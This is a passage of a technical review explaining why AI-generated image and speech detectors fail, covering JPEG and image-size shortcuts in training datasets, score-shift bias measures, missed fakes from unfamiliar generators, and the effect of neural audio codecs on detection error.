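Compression can cause a detector to miss a fake by removing the evidence it needs, but this doesn't explain everything Grommelt and colleagues found when they tested detectors trained on GenImage. That dataset stores its photographs as JPEGs, mostly at quality 96, and its synthetic images as PNGs.

They began by compressing the synthetic test images. Even at quality 95, where the eye can hardly tell the compressed image from the original, accuracy fell steeply. It averaged 53.9% over all combinations of training and test generator, little better than guessing. Nearly all the errors were compressed fakes that the detectors passed as real, while they still seldom flagged real photographs as fake.

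Compression might simply have erased the traces, so the team also ran the experiment on photographs. They took faces from FFHQ, stored as PNG files, and gave them to the detector trained on GenImage's Midjourney images:

| Photographs saved as | Correctly classified as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 99.99% |
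| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% |

Compressing photographs reduced the detector's false alarms from about one photograph in five to none. Lost evidence alone does not explain this drop, because photographs contain no generator traces for compression to destroy. If that were the only problem, the detector's verdicts should have stayed much the same or become less certain. The detector had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign that an image is real.

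The FFHQ photographs had been through interpolation, which can leave traces similar to a generator's. Compression may have produced some of the improvement just by removing these traces, and the experiment on photographs can't rule that out. Retraining is a better test because it changes the detector's training data but not the test pictures.

For this, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs of quality 96 and compressed the synthetic training images to the same quality. They then compared the new detectors with the old ones on compressed test images. The figures are accuracies averaged over all pairs of generators:

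| Quality of test images | Trained on GenImage as released | Trained with every image at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

The detector trained on images from BigGAN, the only GAN in the benchmark, changed most with retraining. It had classified all synthetic images at quality 95 as real, but after retraining it kept nearly all of its performance down to quality 60.

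Both causes seem to have contributed to the results in the table. Removing the format difference added 13 points at quality 95, so the shortcut had been hurting performance. But the retrained detectors still fell to 55% at quality 60, and this remaining loss seems to come from destroyed evidence. Some of it may also come from unfamiliar processing, because most of the test photographs had already been compressed once and were now compressed again.

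Retraining also made the detectors slightly better on unseen generators. This surprised the team, because all the GenImage subsets share the format difference, so removing it should have taken away a clue that worked on all of them. The team suggests that detectors without the shortcut may have had to learn more robust traces, or that the old detectors may have learned to tell real JPEG artefacts from a diffusion model's imitation of them, which would transfer poorly to other models.

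### Image size as another shortcut

GenImage's synthetic images come in only four sizes, from 128 by 128 pixels for BigGAN to 1,024 by 1,024 for Midjourney. Its photographs vary in size, and many measure around 450 pixels on each side. Resizing them all to 224 by 224 changes some images more than others and leaves different traces, which a detector can use to infer the original size. Cropping doesn't fully solve the problem, because objects will still appear larger or smaller.

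Grommelt and colleagues tested for this shortcut by running the detectors they had retrained at a single JPEG quality on photographs of many sizes. The detectors tended to make more mistakes on photographs whose size matched the synthetic images in their training data. The BigGAN detector got most photographs right, except those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, which makes sense because its synthetic images were 512 pixels wide and most of the photographs were a similar size.

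They then trained detectors with both shortcuts removed. They used the three generators that produce images of 512 by 512 pixels, chose photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side, kept every image at quality 96, and balanced the kinds of objects shown. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Even so, average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer.

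These gains probably overstate the benefit a little. The new detectors had been trained only on compressed images, so the team compressed the PNG test images to quality 96 for them, which removed one source of error. Some scores still fell. A detector trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size, so part of its earlier success there had come from using image size as a shortcut.

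### The same flaw in other datasets

GenImage is typical of common datasets. Grommelt and colleagues list six, and in all of them the synthetic images are PNG files while all or most of the photographs have been compressed as JPEGs. In one, the makers had also saved the photographs as PNG files, but changing the file type doesn't remove the traces that earlier compression left in the pixels.

This imbalance may have a large effect. Cozzolino and colleagues tested DIRE, a detector whose training data had the imbalance, on Stable Diffusion and DALL·E images with two different sets of real photographs. Its AUC was above 0.99 with photographs from COCO, an ordinary web collection, but between 0.36 and 0.48, worse than guessing, with raw camera files from RAISE. The team suspects JPEG bias, although the synthetic images weren't identical in the two tests.

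Some newer work keeps the imbalance and then tests whether the detector relies on it. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) followed DIRE's format in its main tests, then retrained its detector on PNG files only and tested it on PNG images and on JPEG copies at qualities 95 and 75. Performance stayed high throughout, which is good evidence that this detector doesn't need the shortcut. A cleaner approach is to remove the difference from the start, as *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) did by saving every image with identical quantisation tables. Besides size and format, *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists semantic content and source-specific preprocessing among the features that can separate the classes by accident.

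### Measuring bias with score shifts

Researchers usually test robustness by compressing real and synthetic images equally and reporting the accuracy. This can hide a bias, because the detector may gain on one class what it loses on the other. Ricker and colleagues instead compare an image's score before and after processing. If C(x) is the detector's score for image x, from 0 for real to 1 for synthetic, and T(x) is the processed image, the score shift is

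Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x).

If compression lowers an image's score from 0.9 to 0.3, the shift is −0.6, towards "real". The researchers average the shifts separately for real and synthetic images. Suppose compression moves the average photograph from 0.1 to 0.4 and the average fake from 0.9 to 0.6. The shifts, +0.3 and −0.3, add up to zero, so the detector has become less certain without favouring either class. If the average photograph instead moves from 0.6 to 0.1 and the average fake from 0.9 to 0.2, the shifts, −0.5 and −0.7, add up to −1.2, so the detector has moved strongly towards "real".

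To get one number for each detector, Ricker and colleagues add the two average shifts at every compression level, drop the sign, and average over the levels:

sensitivity = average over levels of |mean Δ for real images + mean Δ for synthetic images|.

It ranges from 0 to 2.

They demonstrated the measure with three detectors of the same design, a single trained layer on top of CLIP. All three learned from the same 800 photographs and 800 matching images made with FLUX. Only the treatment of the training images differed:

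| Training images | Mean shift, real | Mean shift, synthetic | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random JPEG compression of both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real images at quality 80, synthetic ones uncompressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Synthetic images at quality 80, real ones uncompressed | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

This answers the objection about the FFHQ faces more directly. The detectors used the same network and were tested on the same photographs, but compression pushed one detector's verdicts towards "real" and another's towards "synthetic", depending on which class had been compressed in training. Erasing misleading traces couldn't have both effects. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses both classes equally, would have given similar results for the two biased detectors, even though they make opposite mistakes.

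The sensitivity figure, however, assumes that a detector without evidence will drift towards 0.5. A detector that looks for a generator's trace and finds none may instead classify the image as real. The peak-counting detector of Mandelli and colleagues works this way, so compression would lower its scores for fakes but might hardly change its scores for photographs. The formula would then indicate a bias even though the detector was never trained. The shift for photographs is therefore more informative, as it was in the experiment on faces.

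### Six published detectors

Ricker and colleagues then measured six published detectors on RAISE photographs and synthetic images made from descriptions of them. They compressed the images at qualities from 100 down to 10:

| Detector | Mean shift, real | Mean shift, synthetic | Sensitivity to JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
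| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

UnivFD, which Chandra and colleagues call UFD, has low sensitivity but separates real from synthetic images poorly, so a detector can be nearly unbiased and still of little use. B-Free, whose developers took several steps to avoid dataset bias, was the least sensitive, though its sensitivity was higher on a second pair of image sets.

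Compression lowered AIDE's scores for photographs by an average of 0.547. Scores can't go below 0, so the uncompressed photographs must have averaged at least 0.547, which is on the synthetic side of 0.5. Compression moved them back to the real side. This also explains the study's odd finding that AIDE's accuracy and AUC on these images rose as compression got stronger. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the detector was robust.

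Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE and SPAI react as they do because both rely on frequency information, which JPEG alters. A simpler explanation for AIDE is its training data, which paired ImageNet photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. One of the GenImage subsets has the same pairing, and detectors trained on it learn exactly this shortcut. SPAI seems different. Its scores for photographs rose slightly while its scores for fakes fell, which looks more like a loss of evidence with a tilt towards "real".

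WebP, a compression format common on the web, changed the scores of DRCT, RINE and SPAI noticeably more than JPEG did, and shifted DRCT's towards "synthetic". The researchers think these detectors may not have been trained on WebP files. Enlarging images raised the scores of UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI, while shrinking them lowered those of UnivFD and SPAI. AIDE's scores varied erratically with the enlargement factor. Rotation affected all six detectors, and removing the colour caused RINE and SPAI to classify many fakes as real.

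So a detector can be steady under JPEG and still fail on a format that its developers didn't try. The method needs the same image before and after processing, so it can't measure bias related to what a picture shows. Hidden differences between the test sets could also affect the shifts.

### When compression seems to help

A biased test set can mislead researchers even about "training-free" detectors, which calculate a score from an existing general-purpose network and never train on labelled real and synthetic images. Zhou and Wang (2026) audited two of these detectors in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, using 800 photographs and 700 synthetic images from GenImage.

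The first, modelled on a detector called AEROBLADE, passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which squeezes it into a small grid of numbers and rebuilds it. Synthetic images should survive the round trip with less change. A second network, either AlexNet or VGG-16, measures how different the two versions look. Zhou and Wang also prepared the images in two ways, by resizing them to 512 pixels or by cropping them at their original resolution. The table gives the AUCs:

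| Comparison network | Preparation | As supplied | JPEG, quality 70 | JPEG, quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Resized | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet | Original resolution | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| VGG-16 | Resized | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG-16 | Original resolution | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.694 |

Compression appears to improve detection in the first row but makes it worse in the second. Both rows use the same images, compression and scoring method, and differ only in the preparation.

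Zhou and Wang attribute part of the apparent improvement to GenImage's file formats. The photographs were already JPEGs, so further compression changed them less than it changed the uncompressed fakes. When they saved every image at quality 95 before compressing it further, the rise in AUC shrank from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining rise came from BigGAN, whose AUC climbed from 0.879 to 0.979. They suspect that compression has an unusual effect on BigGAN's images, which are small and had been enlarged. Even the original rise was slightly smaller than the margin of error for an AUC from this many images, which is about 0.025 either way, but the difference is more reliable than that margin suggests because it compares the same images before and after compression.

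The choice between resizing and cropping mattered even more for individual generators. With VGG-16, resizing instead of cropping raised the AUC for BigGAN from 0.528 to 0.911 but lowered it for Midjourney from 0.989 to 0.834. The drop for Midjourney would make sense if the evidence in its images is in the finest detail, because resizing a 1,024-pixel image to 512 pixels halves its resolution, while cropping preserves it.

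The other detector, modelled on one called RIGID, adds a little random noise to an image and measures how much a network's internal description of the image changes. It relies on the assumption that photographs change less than fakes. At one noise level, the assumption was wrong for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, with AUCs of 0.408 and 0.445. At a fifth of that level, it held for all seven generators, though only barely for Stable Diffusion. At six times that level, it failed for six of the seven. The noise the detector adds can therefore reverse its verdicts, even on images that no social network has processed.

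Similar problems complicate tests on more realistic pictures. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested several detectors on FFHQ photographs and faces from StyleGAN, a well-known GAN, and then on a collection of screenshots. Performance collapsed on the screenshots. In the first set, all the photographs had one quantisation table and all the fakes had another, so a program could have told them apart from the file header alone. Taking screenshots rescales and recompresses every image in the same way, which removes that clue. According to the paper, the detectors may have lost a compression cue or may have failed to generalise to a new kind of image, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

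## Why do image detectors miss generators they were not trained on?

Detectors lose accuracy when images are compressed or resized, but they also miss unprocessed images from unfamiliar generators. Different kinds of generators leave different traces, and a classifier tends to learn only the traces in its training data.

### How the traces differ

A GAN makes a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers several times. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes two common ways to do this and says both can distort the picture's frequencies. One enlarges the grid with a simple method, such as copying values, and then filters it. The other, transposed convolution, multiplies each value by a short row of weights, places the results at regular intervals on the larger grid, and adds them where they overlap.

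Suppose every value in a row is 10, and a layer doubles the row's width with the weights 0.6, 1 and 0.6. Half of the new pixels receive only a middle weight, which gives 10 × 1 = 10. The pixels between them receive an outer weight from each side, which gives 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.6 = 12. The flat row becomes a ripple:

10, 12, 10, 12, 10, 12

Weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would have kept the row flat, but training doesn't guarantee weights that balance this way. If the next layer doubles the picture's size again, the ripple repeats every 4 pixels instead of every 2. The ripple appears as a spike in a plot of the picture's frequencies.

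Some diffusion models, such as ADM, remove noise directly from the pixels. In others, including Stable Diffusion, much of the trace comes from the learned decoder that produces the final pixels. Mandelli and colleagues note that a real photograph passed through a generator's autoencoder, with no diffusion, comes out with artefacts similar to those of a fully synthetic image.

A detector may therefore detect images from one diffusion model and miss those from another. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports GenImage results for Aligned, a detector designed for models with a learned decoder. Aligned was more than 99% accurate on Stable Diffusion and on Wukong, which has a similar design. Its accuracy was 52% on ADM and 58% on GLIDE, two diffusion models that work on pixels, and 51% on the GAN in the benchmark.

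Autoregressive models also usually produce the final pixels with a decoder. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes two of the newest commercial systems, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, as multimodal language models. Their makers have published few details of how these systems produce the final pixels, so outsiders can't easily predict which older family of generators their traces will resemble.

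Researchers disagree about how visible the traces of diffusion models are. *From Detection to Localization* (2026) reports strong peaks from ProGAN and StyleGAN2 but weak or absent ones from Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) also describes diffusion traces as subtler. But Mandelli and colleagues saw clear peaks from every generator they examined, in a different pattern for each. Analyses like theirs often use a neural network to filter out the visible content, which may reveal peaks that simpler filters miss. Either way, a detector that has learned a GAN's pattern won't find the same pattern in a diffusion image.

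### Why unfamiliar fakes pass as real

The most influential explanation comes from Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. They took the ResNet-50 detector that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had trained on ProGAN and measured its accuracy on real and synthetic images separately:

| Generator | Kind | Real images classified correctly | Synthetic images caught |
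|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.64% | 62.91% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| LDM | Diffusion with a learned decoder | 99.61% | 3.05% |
| Guided diffusion | Diffusion on pixels | 99.14% | 4.67% |
| DALL-E (open version) | Autoregressive | 99.61% | 4.9% |

In the last three rows, overall accuracy is close to 50%, but the detector wasn't guessing. It classified almost every image as real.

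Ojha and colleagues then plotted the network's internal descriptions of four sets of images. ProGAN's fakes formed a tight cluster of their own, while the diffusion fakes fell into a looser cluster with both sets of real photographs. The team also averaged the fine detail of 2,000 images per generator and found a regular frequency pattern in images from two GANs but not in those from two diffusion models.

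They concluded that the network had learned little besides ProGAN's fingerprint. Training only requires it to separate the two classes, and recognising one repeated pattern is easier than learning all the ways an image can be real. "Real" then becomes what they call a sink class, which includes every image without the fingerprint, even fakes from other generator families.

If this explanation is right, a detector should miss most fakes from unfamiliar families but raise few false alarms. Detectors trained on diffusion images should miss GAN images, and vice versa. Lowering the threshold should help little, because a fake without the fingerprint would score about the same as a photograph.

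Ojha and colleagues tested the last two. They trained the same kind of network on LDM images and measured its average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks synthetic images above real ones. Guessing gives about 50% when the classes are equal in size, and the network scored only 60% on GANs. To test the threshold, they chose the best value for the ProGAN detector on each test set using the labels, which would not normally be available. Its accuracy on the diffusion models LDM and guided diffusion and on DALL-E rose from about 52% to between 60% and 65%. That is still poor, but it is higher than the strict version of the argument allows, so some faint evidence must have carried over from ProGAN.

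A larger network, CLIP, did slightly worse than the ResNet-50 when all of it was trained on the same images. The team's solution, UFD, leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only the added layer. It averaged about 82% on the unfamiliar diffusion and autoregressive images, compared with 53% to 58% for the fully trained networks.

### Twenty-three detectors and 291 generators

In February 2026, Ren, Zhou and colleagues reported a much larger test in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*. They ran 23 ready-made versions of 16 detection methods on 12 datasets covering 291 generators. They did not retrain any detector and left every threshold at 0.5. Mean accuracy was 75.0% for the best detector, Community-Forensics, and 37.5% for the worst, a version of the ProGAN detector from 2019.

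Detector rankings varied between datasets. Ren and colleagues compared them with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two datasets put the detectors in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and negative when one tends to reverse the other. They report values from 0.01 to 0.87, but their chart shows −0.14 between WildFake, which includes many older generators, and MNW, which includes recent commercial ones. The WildFake rankings would therefore not have helped someone choose a detector for MNW's images.

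On three recent generators, Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7, the average accuracy of all the detectors was only 18% to 30%. These figures are almost certainly recall on synthetic images alone, although the paper doesn't state this. The chart labels the dataset "MNW_fake", and several detectors score between 2% and 5% on it. To score that low on a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, a detector would have to get nearly every image wrong in both classes, whereas on a set of fakes it need only classify nearly all of them as real. The average detector therefore missed between 70% and 82% of these images, as expected from the sink-class argument, but the figures don't measure false alarms.

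The same problem affects the overall means. Scores on the GPT-4o dataset range from 0% to 100%, so it probably contains only fakes too. If so, the 75.0% and 37.5% means combine recall on some datasets with accuracy on others, and 50% isn't the right baseline for them. This mixture also explains some of the instability in the rankings, because a detector that readily flags images as fake will tend to rank higher on an all-fake dataset than on a mixed one, even if it separates real images from fakes equally well in both.

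Default thresholds probably made the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. Ren and colleagues mention cases with an AUC above 0.8 but an accuracy below 50%, where a different threshold would have helped. Most people who download a detector would use the default, though, so the test is realistic in that respect.

Four of the paper's ten authors give addresses at scam.ai, a company that sells detection. The study covers only free detectors, and such a company benefits if they perform badly. The paper also contains careless errors. Its main chart gives the detector SAFE a score of 3% on MNW, while an appendix gives 62.5%. Its bibliography names the wrong authors for *Fit for Purpose?*, the study of political deepfakes by Lin and colleagues. The exact figures are therefore not very trustworthy, but several later studies support the general finding.

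### Misses and false alarms on newer generators

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026 and matched them with real images of similar subjects. It saved every image as JPEG so that detectors couldn't use file format to tell real from fake. Of 15 ready-made detectors, 12 classified at least 86% of the real images correctly but caught fewer than 12% of the fakes. No detector's average precision exceeded 59.2%, so changing the threshold would not have made any of them useful.

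*DailyBench* shows the same tendency, with some striking exceptions. Jiang and colleagues had a model describe real photographs and gave the descriptions to seven recent generators. They discarded images that a program rated as unattractive, so that obvious failures wouldn't make the test easier. Detectors with 91% to 96% accuracy on GenImage fell to between 52% and 79%. The table gives recall for four of the generators, with each detector's false positive rate averaged over the test sets:

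| Detector | False positive rate | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| LTD | 0% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 69% |
| ForgeLens | 0% | 1% | 7% | 0% | 99% |
| SAFE | 5% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 78% |
| B-Free | 10% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| DINO-Det | 6% | 87% | 59% | 29% | 54% |
| NPR | 38% | 79% | 81% | 59% | 91% |
| Effort | 61% | 74% | 89% | 85% | 97% |
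| LOTA | 92% | 91% | 89% | 90% | 96% |

Most of the 16 existing detectors in the study resemble the upper rows, and 13 wrongly flagged fewer than one in five real images as fake. UFD, which Ojha and colleagues designed to avoid the sink class, is now an extreme example of that problem.

However, some fakes were missed because the threshold was too high. Aligned caught only 16% of the FLUX.1 images, yet its average precision on them was 92.5%. It scored most of these fakes higher than the photographs, but still below the 0.5 threshold. An unfamiliar generator can therefore leave a weaker version of a familiar fingerprint, which a detector with a well-chosen threshold could use.

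LOTA is the clearest exception to the prediction. It was 98.5% accurate on GenImage but flagged about 92% of the photographs in *DailyBench*. It may have learned a fingerprint of GenImage's photographs, such as their compression, and classified anything without it as synthetic. That would be the same mechanism in reverse, with "synthetic" as the sink class. The argument of Ojha and colleagues implies misses only when the easiest pattern to learn belongs to the fakes, but in a dataset where real and fake images differ in format, that pattern may belong to the real images.

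Zhang and colleagues also found false alarms. In their test on images from GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, a detector called PGC wrongly flagged 80.6% of real photographs of natural scenes and textures as fake. They had resized, compressed and slightly blurred all the images, which may have made real photographs resemble fakes.

The balance between misses and false alarms also varies across studies. UFD's false positive rate was 1% in *DailyBench* and 45% in *AIGI-26*, while NPR's was 38% and 2%, respectively. The studies prepared their images differently and may have used different released versions of the detectors. Users therefore can't assume that a detector's tendency to miss fakes will carry over to other material.

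### Why some new generators are easier

A generator's age is a poor guide to how hard its images are to detect. ForgeLens caught 99% of the GPT-Image-2 images in *DailyBench* and none of those from Nano Banana 2, although both generators date from 2026. The samples are small (274 and 245 images), but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

*DailyBench* also includes real photographs in which a generator removed or replaced one object. Such edits are usually harder to detect than whole synthetic images, probably because most of the picture is still the original. ForgeLens caught fewer than 0.1% of the edits made with FLUX-Fill but 87% of those made with GPT-Image-2. It must be responding to something that GPT-Image-2 adds to nearly all of its output. GPT-Image-2 may redraw the whole picture and leave traces throughout, or its files may differ from the photographs in format or size.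 The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on about 6,000 real posters, charts, receipts, tables and app screenshots, and a similar number generated by GPT-Image-2. Four of the detectors caught only 8% to 17% of the fakes, with false positive rates between 1% and 6%. The fifth, NPR, caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 3%. It missed nearly all the fake tables, so it must have caught about 97% of the other fakes.

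NPR measures relationships between neighbouring pixels, which upsampling disturbs. *TextRich* suggests that GPT-Image-2 leaves such traces in its images, which would make them easy for NPR to detect. Compressing the images at JPEG quality 65 reduced NPR's recall to nearly zero in all six categories, as expected if the evidence was in the finest detail. This also fits *AIGI-26*, where every image was a JPEG and NPR detected only 5.4% of the fakes.

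However, blurring the images hardly changed NPR's accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The blur was strong enough to smooth away most differences between neighbouring pixels, so it should have damaged an upsampling trace at least as much as compression did. File format doesn't explain all the results either. It could have helped NPR, because the generated images were PNG files and some of the real ones were JPEGs, but NPR missed the generated tables, which were also PNG files. NPR may have relied on several clues at once.

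The autoregressive generator Infinity was easier still for many detectors. DINO-Det caught 98.5% of its images and B-Free caught 95.2%, although B-Free had caught almost nothing from GPT-Image-2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that autoregressive generation leaves distinct statistical patterns that are easier to tell from photographs. Distinct patterns can't be enough, because a detector with a sink class labels any unfamiliar pattern as real, as UFD and SAFE did when each caught fewer than 1% of the Infinity images. The detectors that succeeded probably did so because Infinity's traces resemble those of fakes in their training data.

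Jiang and colleagues left Infinity out of the main benchmark because its many easily detected images would have raised the scores. This is reasonable for a test meant to be difficult, but the averages in *DailyBench* therefore overstate how hard recent generators as a group are to detect.

The hard generators also leave traces that a detector can use. Ding and colleagues retrained the 2019 ResNet-50 design on 12,660 images, half of them synthetic and from the same 26 generators as the test set. The share of fakes it detected rose from 9% to 87%, while the share of real images it classified correctly fell from 96% to 83%. Both versions used the same kind of network and were tested on JPEGs, so the earlier one had missed these fakes because of what it had learned.

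## Why do audio detectors fail on new speech generators and compressed speech?

Speech detectors share two weaknesses with image detectors. They learn the traces of the generators in their training data, and compression can erase those traces or add similar ones. Neural audio codecs add a further difficulty for speech. Google's Lyra compresses real speech for slow connections, and many voice generators use the same general kind of codec to produce their sound, so the same trace can appear in a genuine call and in a fake.

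### What the detectors take in

Older detectors start from either a spectrum or the raw wave. A spectral detector cuts the recording into short frames, measures the energy in each frequency band, and classifies the resulting chart, called a spectrogram, as an image detector classifies a picture. Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) rebuilt twelve published designs and tested them under the same conditions in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* Mel spectrograms, which merge high frequencies into broad bands as human hearing does, gave worse results than two other kinds, and replacing them reduced the EER by 37% on average.

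RawNet2 and AASIST take the raw waveform as input. In the RawNet2 baseline used by Wang and colleagues, 20 fixed filters split the waveform into frequency bands, six blocks of layers extract features, and a recurrent layer combines those features over time. AASIST starts similarly but uses graphs instead of the recurrent layer.

All these detectors learn only from labelled clips, and the usual training set is narrow. The training part of ASVspoof 2019 has 2,580 real clips and 22,800 fakes, from 20 speakers and six synthesis systems, according to Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*

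Newer detectors start from a large speech model trained on unlabelled recordings. In that training, the model learns to identify hidden stretches of sound from the sound around them. Because the recordings need no labels, they can cover many voices, languages and microphones. Developers then add a small classifier and train it, often together with the speech model, on labelled real and fake clips. XLS-R, a popular speech model, converts each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers (1,024 in the version with 300 million parameters), and the classifier turns these lists into a score.

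The content of the unlabelled recordings seems to matter. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) describes tests in which older designs overfitted to one dataset, while most speech models transferred better to others. The exception was CLAP, which had been trained mainly on environmental sounds.

### From ASVspoof 2019 to ASVspoof 5

The ASVspoof challenges have provided the standard tests for synthetic speech detection since 2015. The 2019 edition used uniform recordings. *Spooftral* (2026) describes how the 2021 edition added no training data but put its test clips through telephone codecs in one task and through media formats such as MP3 in another.

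Müller and colleagues went further in 2022 by collecting clips that were already online. Their In-the-Wild set has 37.9 hours of speech, including 17.2 hours of deepfakes. The clips cover 58 celebrities and politicians and come from social networks and video platforms, according to the dataset's page, Fraunhofer AISEC's *in the wild*. Nobody controlled which generators, microphones or editing software were used to make them.

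Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, ran seven detectors on both sets, using the weights that the developers had released. Five of them show how the field has moved:

| Detector | Starts from | EER on ASVspoof 2019 | EER on In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Raw wave | 0.83% | 43.02% |
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | Raw wave | 3.81% | 37.48% |
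| XLS-R-SLS | Speech model | 0.24% | 7.46% |
| MMS-300M | Speech model | 0.69% | 2.50% |
| XLS-R-2B | Speech model | 0.15% | 1.32% |

AASIST performed only slightly better than guessing on In-the-Wild, but the newest detectors have almost closed the gap. Most of the improvement came with pretrained speech models. When Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned the 300-million-parameter XLS-R only on ASVspoof 2019 clips, the same labelled data used to train AASIST, its EER on In-the-Wild was 8.28%. MMS-300M did much better at a similar size, so the rest of the gain probably came more from training data than from larger networks.

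Low error on In-the-Wild is evidence only about voices from 2022 and earlier. Detectors could do worse on newer fakes because those fakes are better made, or only because they differ from the old ones. Training the same detector design on new fakes helps separate the two causes. Suppose a detector trained on old fakes has an EER of 1% on old fakes and 20% on new ones, and the same design trained on new fakes has an EER of 3% on new ones. Of the 19-point gap, 2 points would come from the new fakes being harder to detect and 17 from their being different.

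In *Harder or Different?*, Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) similarly divided the gap on ASVspoof data and found the "harder" part practically negligible. They concluded that larger models alone might not help, which fits the comparison above between MMS-300M and the smaller training set.

ASVspoof 5, the 2024 edition, deliberately used fakes that were harder to detect. Contributors tuned their generators against trained detectors, including AASIST and RawNet2. The organisers added filters designed to fool detectors or voice authentication, and trimmed the silence from the ends of the test clips. The test set has 138,688 real clips and 542,086 fakes from 16 new attacks.

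AASIST's EER was 29.12% and RawNet2's was 36.04%, although both were trained on the challenge's own data. The best entry restricted to that data had an EER of 8.61%. Where the rules allowed outside data and pretrained models, the best entry's EER was 2.59%, and most of the strong entries used speech models.

That 2.59% would have been of little use at the fixed threshold that Wang and colleagues also tested, which was about −0.64 on a scale where higher scores mean "real". The top entries scored every clip between 0 and 1, above the threshold, so every fake passed as real. A simple recalibration before the test could have prevented this.

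Recent results look steadier. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) presents a system with an equal error rate (EER) of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. The EER ranged from 0.48% on XTTS to 7.74% on YourTTS, both pretrained voice-cloning systems. It varied less across codecs, staying between 2.88% and 3.49% in ten compressed conditions and reaching 4.48% in the eleventh.

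Two of those conditions used the neural codec EnCodec, one of them after MP3 compression. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports that this combination severely degraded the system it describes, an entry to the original challenge with an EER of only 1.17% on uncompressed clips. EnCodec is the only neural codec in the challenge, and developers can prepare for it, so the newer system's good results may not carry over to other neural codecs.

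### Seven neural codecs

Abdullah and colleagues tested a wider range. They took the evaluation clips from ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and Fake-or-Real (FoR), an older dataset, and passed each clip through seven neural codecs. Real clips kept the label "real" after compression, and fakes stayed "fake". For comparison, the team also compressed each clip with MP3, AAC or Opus, chosen at random, at four bitrates. These are the EERs of XLS-R-2B, the detector that had done best on In-the-Wild:

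| Test set | Uncompressed | MP3, AAC or Opus, 96 kbps | 48 kbps | 24 kbps | 12 kbps | Seven neural codecs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.28% | 15.72% | 30.23% |
| In-the-Wild | 1.32% | 1.37% | 1.50% | 1.71% | 6.18% | 27.77% |
| FoR | 1.01% | 1.06% | 3.71% | 9.80% | 35.67% | 51.20% |

Ordinary compression at 96 kilobits per second (kbps) had almost no effect on detection, and even 24 kbps hardly changed the In-the-Wild results. At 12 kbps, errors rose sharply. The neural codecs were even worse on average, and on FoR the detector did no better than guessing.

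The comparison is somewhat unfair to neural codecs because some run at far lower bitrates. BigCodec runs at around 1 kbps, where MP3 couldn't carry intelligible speech. DAC, at about 8 kbps, produced an EER of 7.57% on In-the-Wild, close to the 6.18% for ordinary codecs at 12 kbps. On the other two datasets, DAC harmed detection less than the ordinary codecs did. Much of the harm may therefore come from extreme compression rather than the type of codec.

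Lost evidence can't fully explain these results. A detector with no evidence left would have an EER near 50%, but XLS-R-2B reached 59.37% with BigCodec on FoR and 64.83% with WavTokenizer, which means it was rating compressed real speech as more suspicious than compressed fakes.

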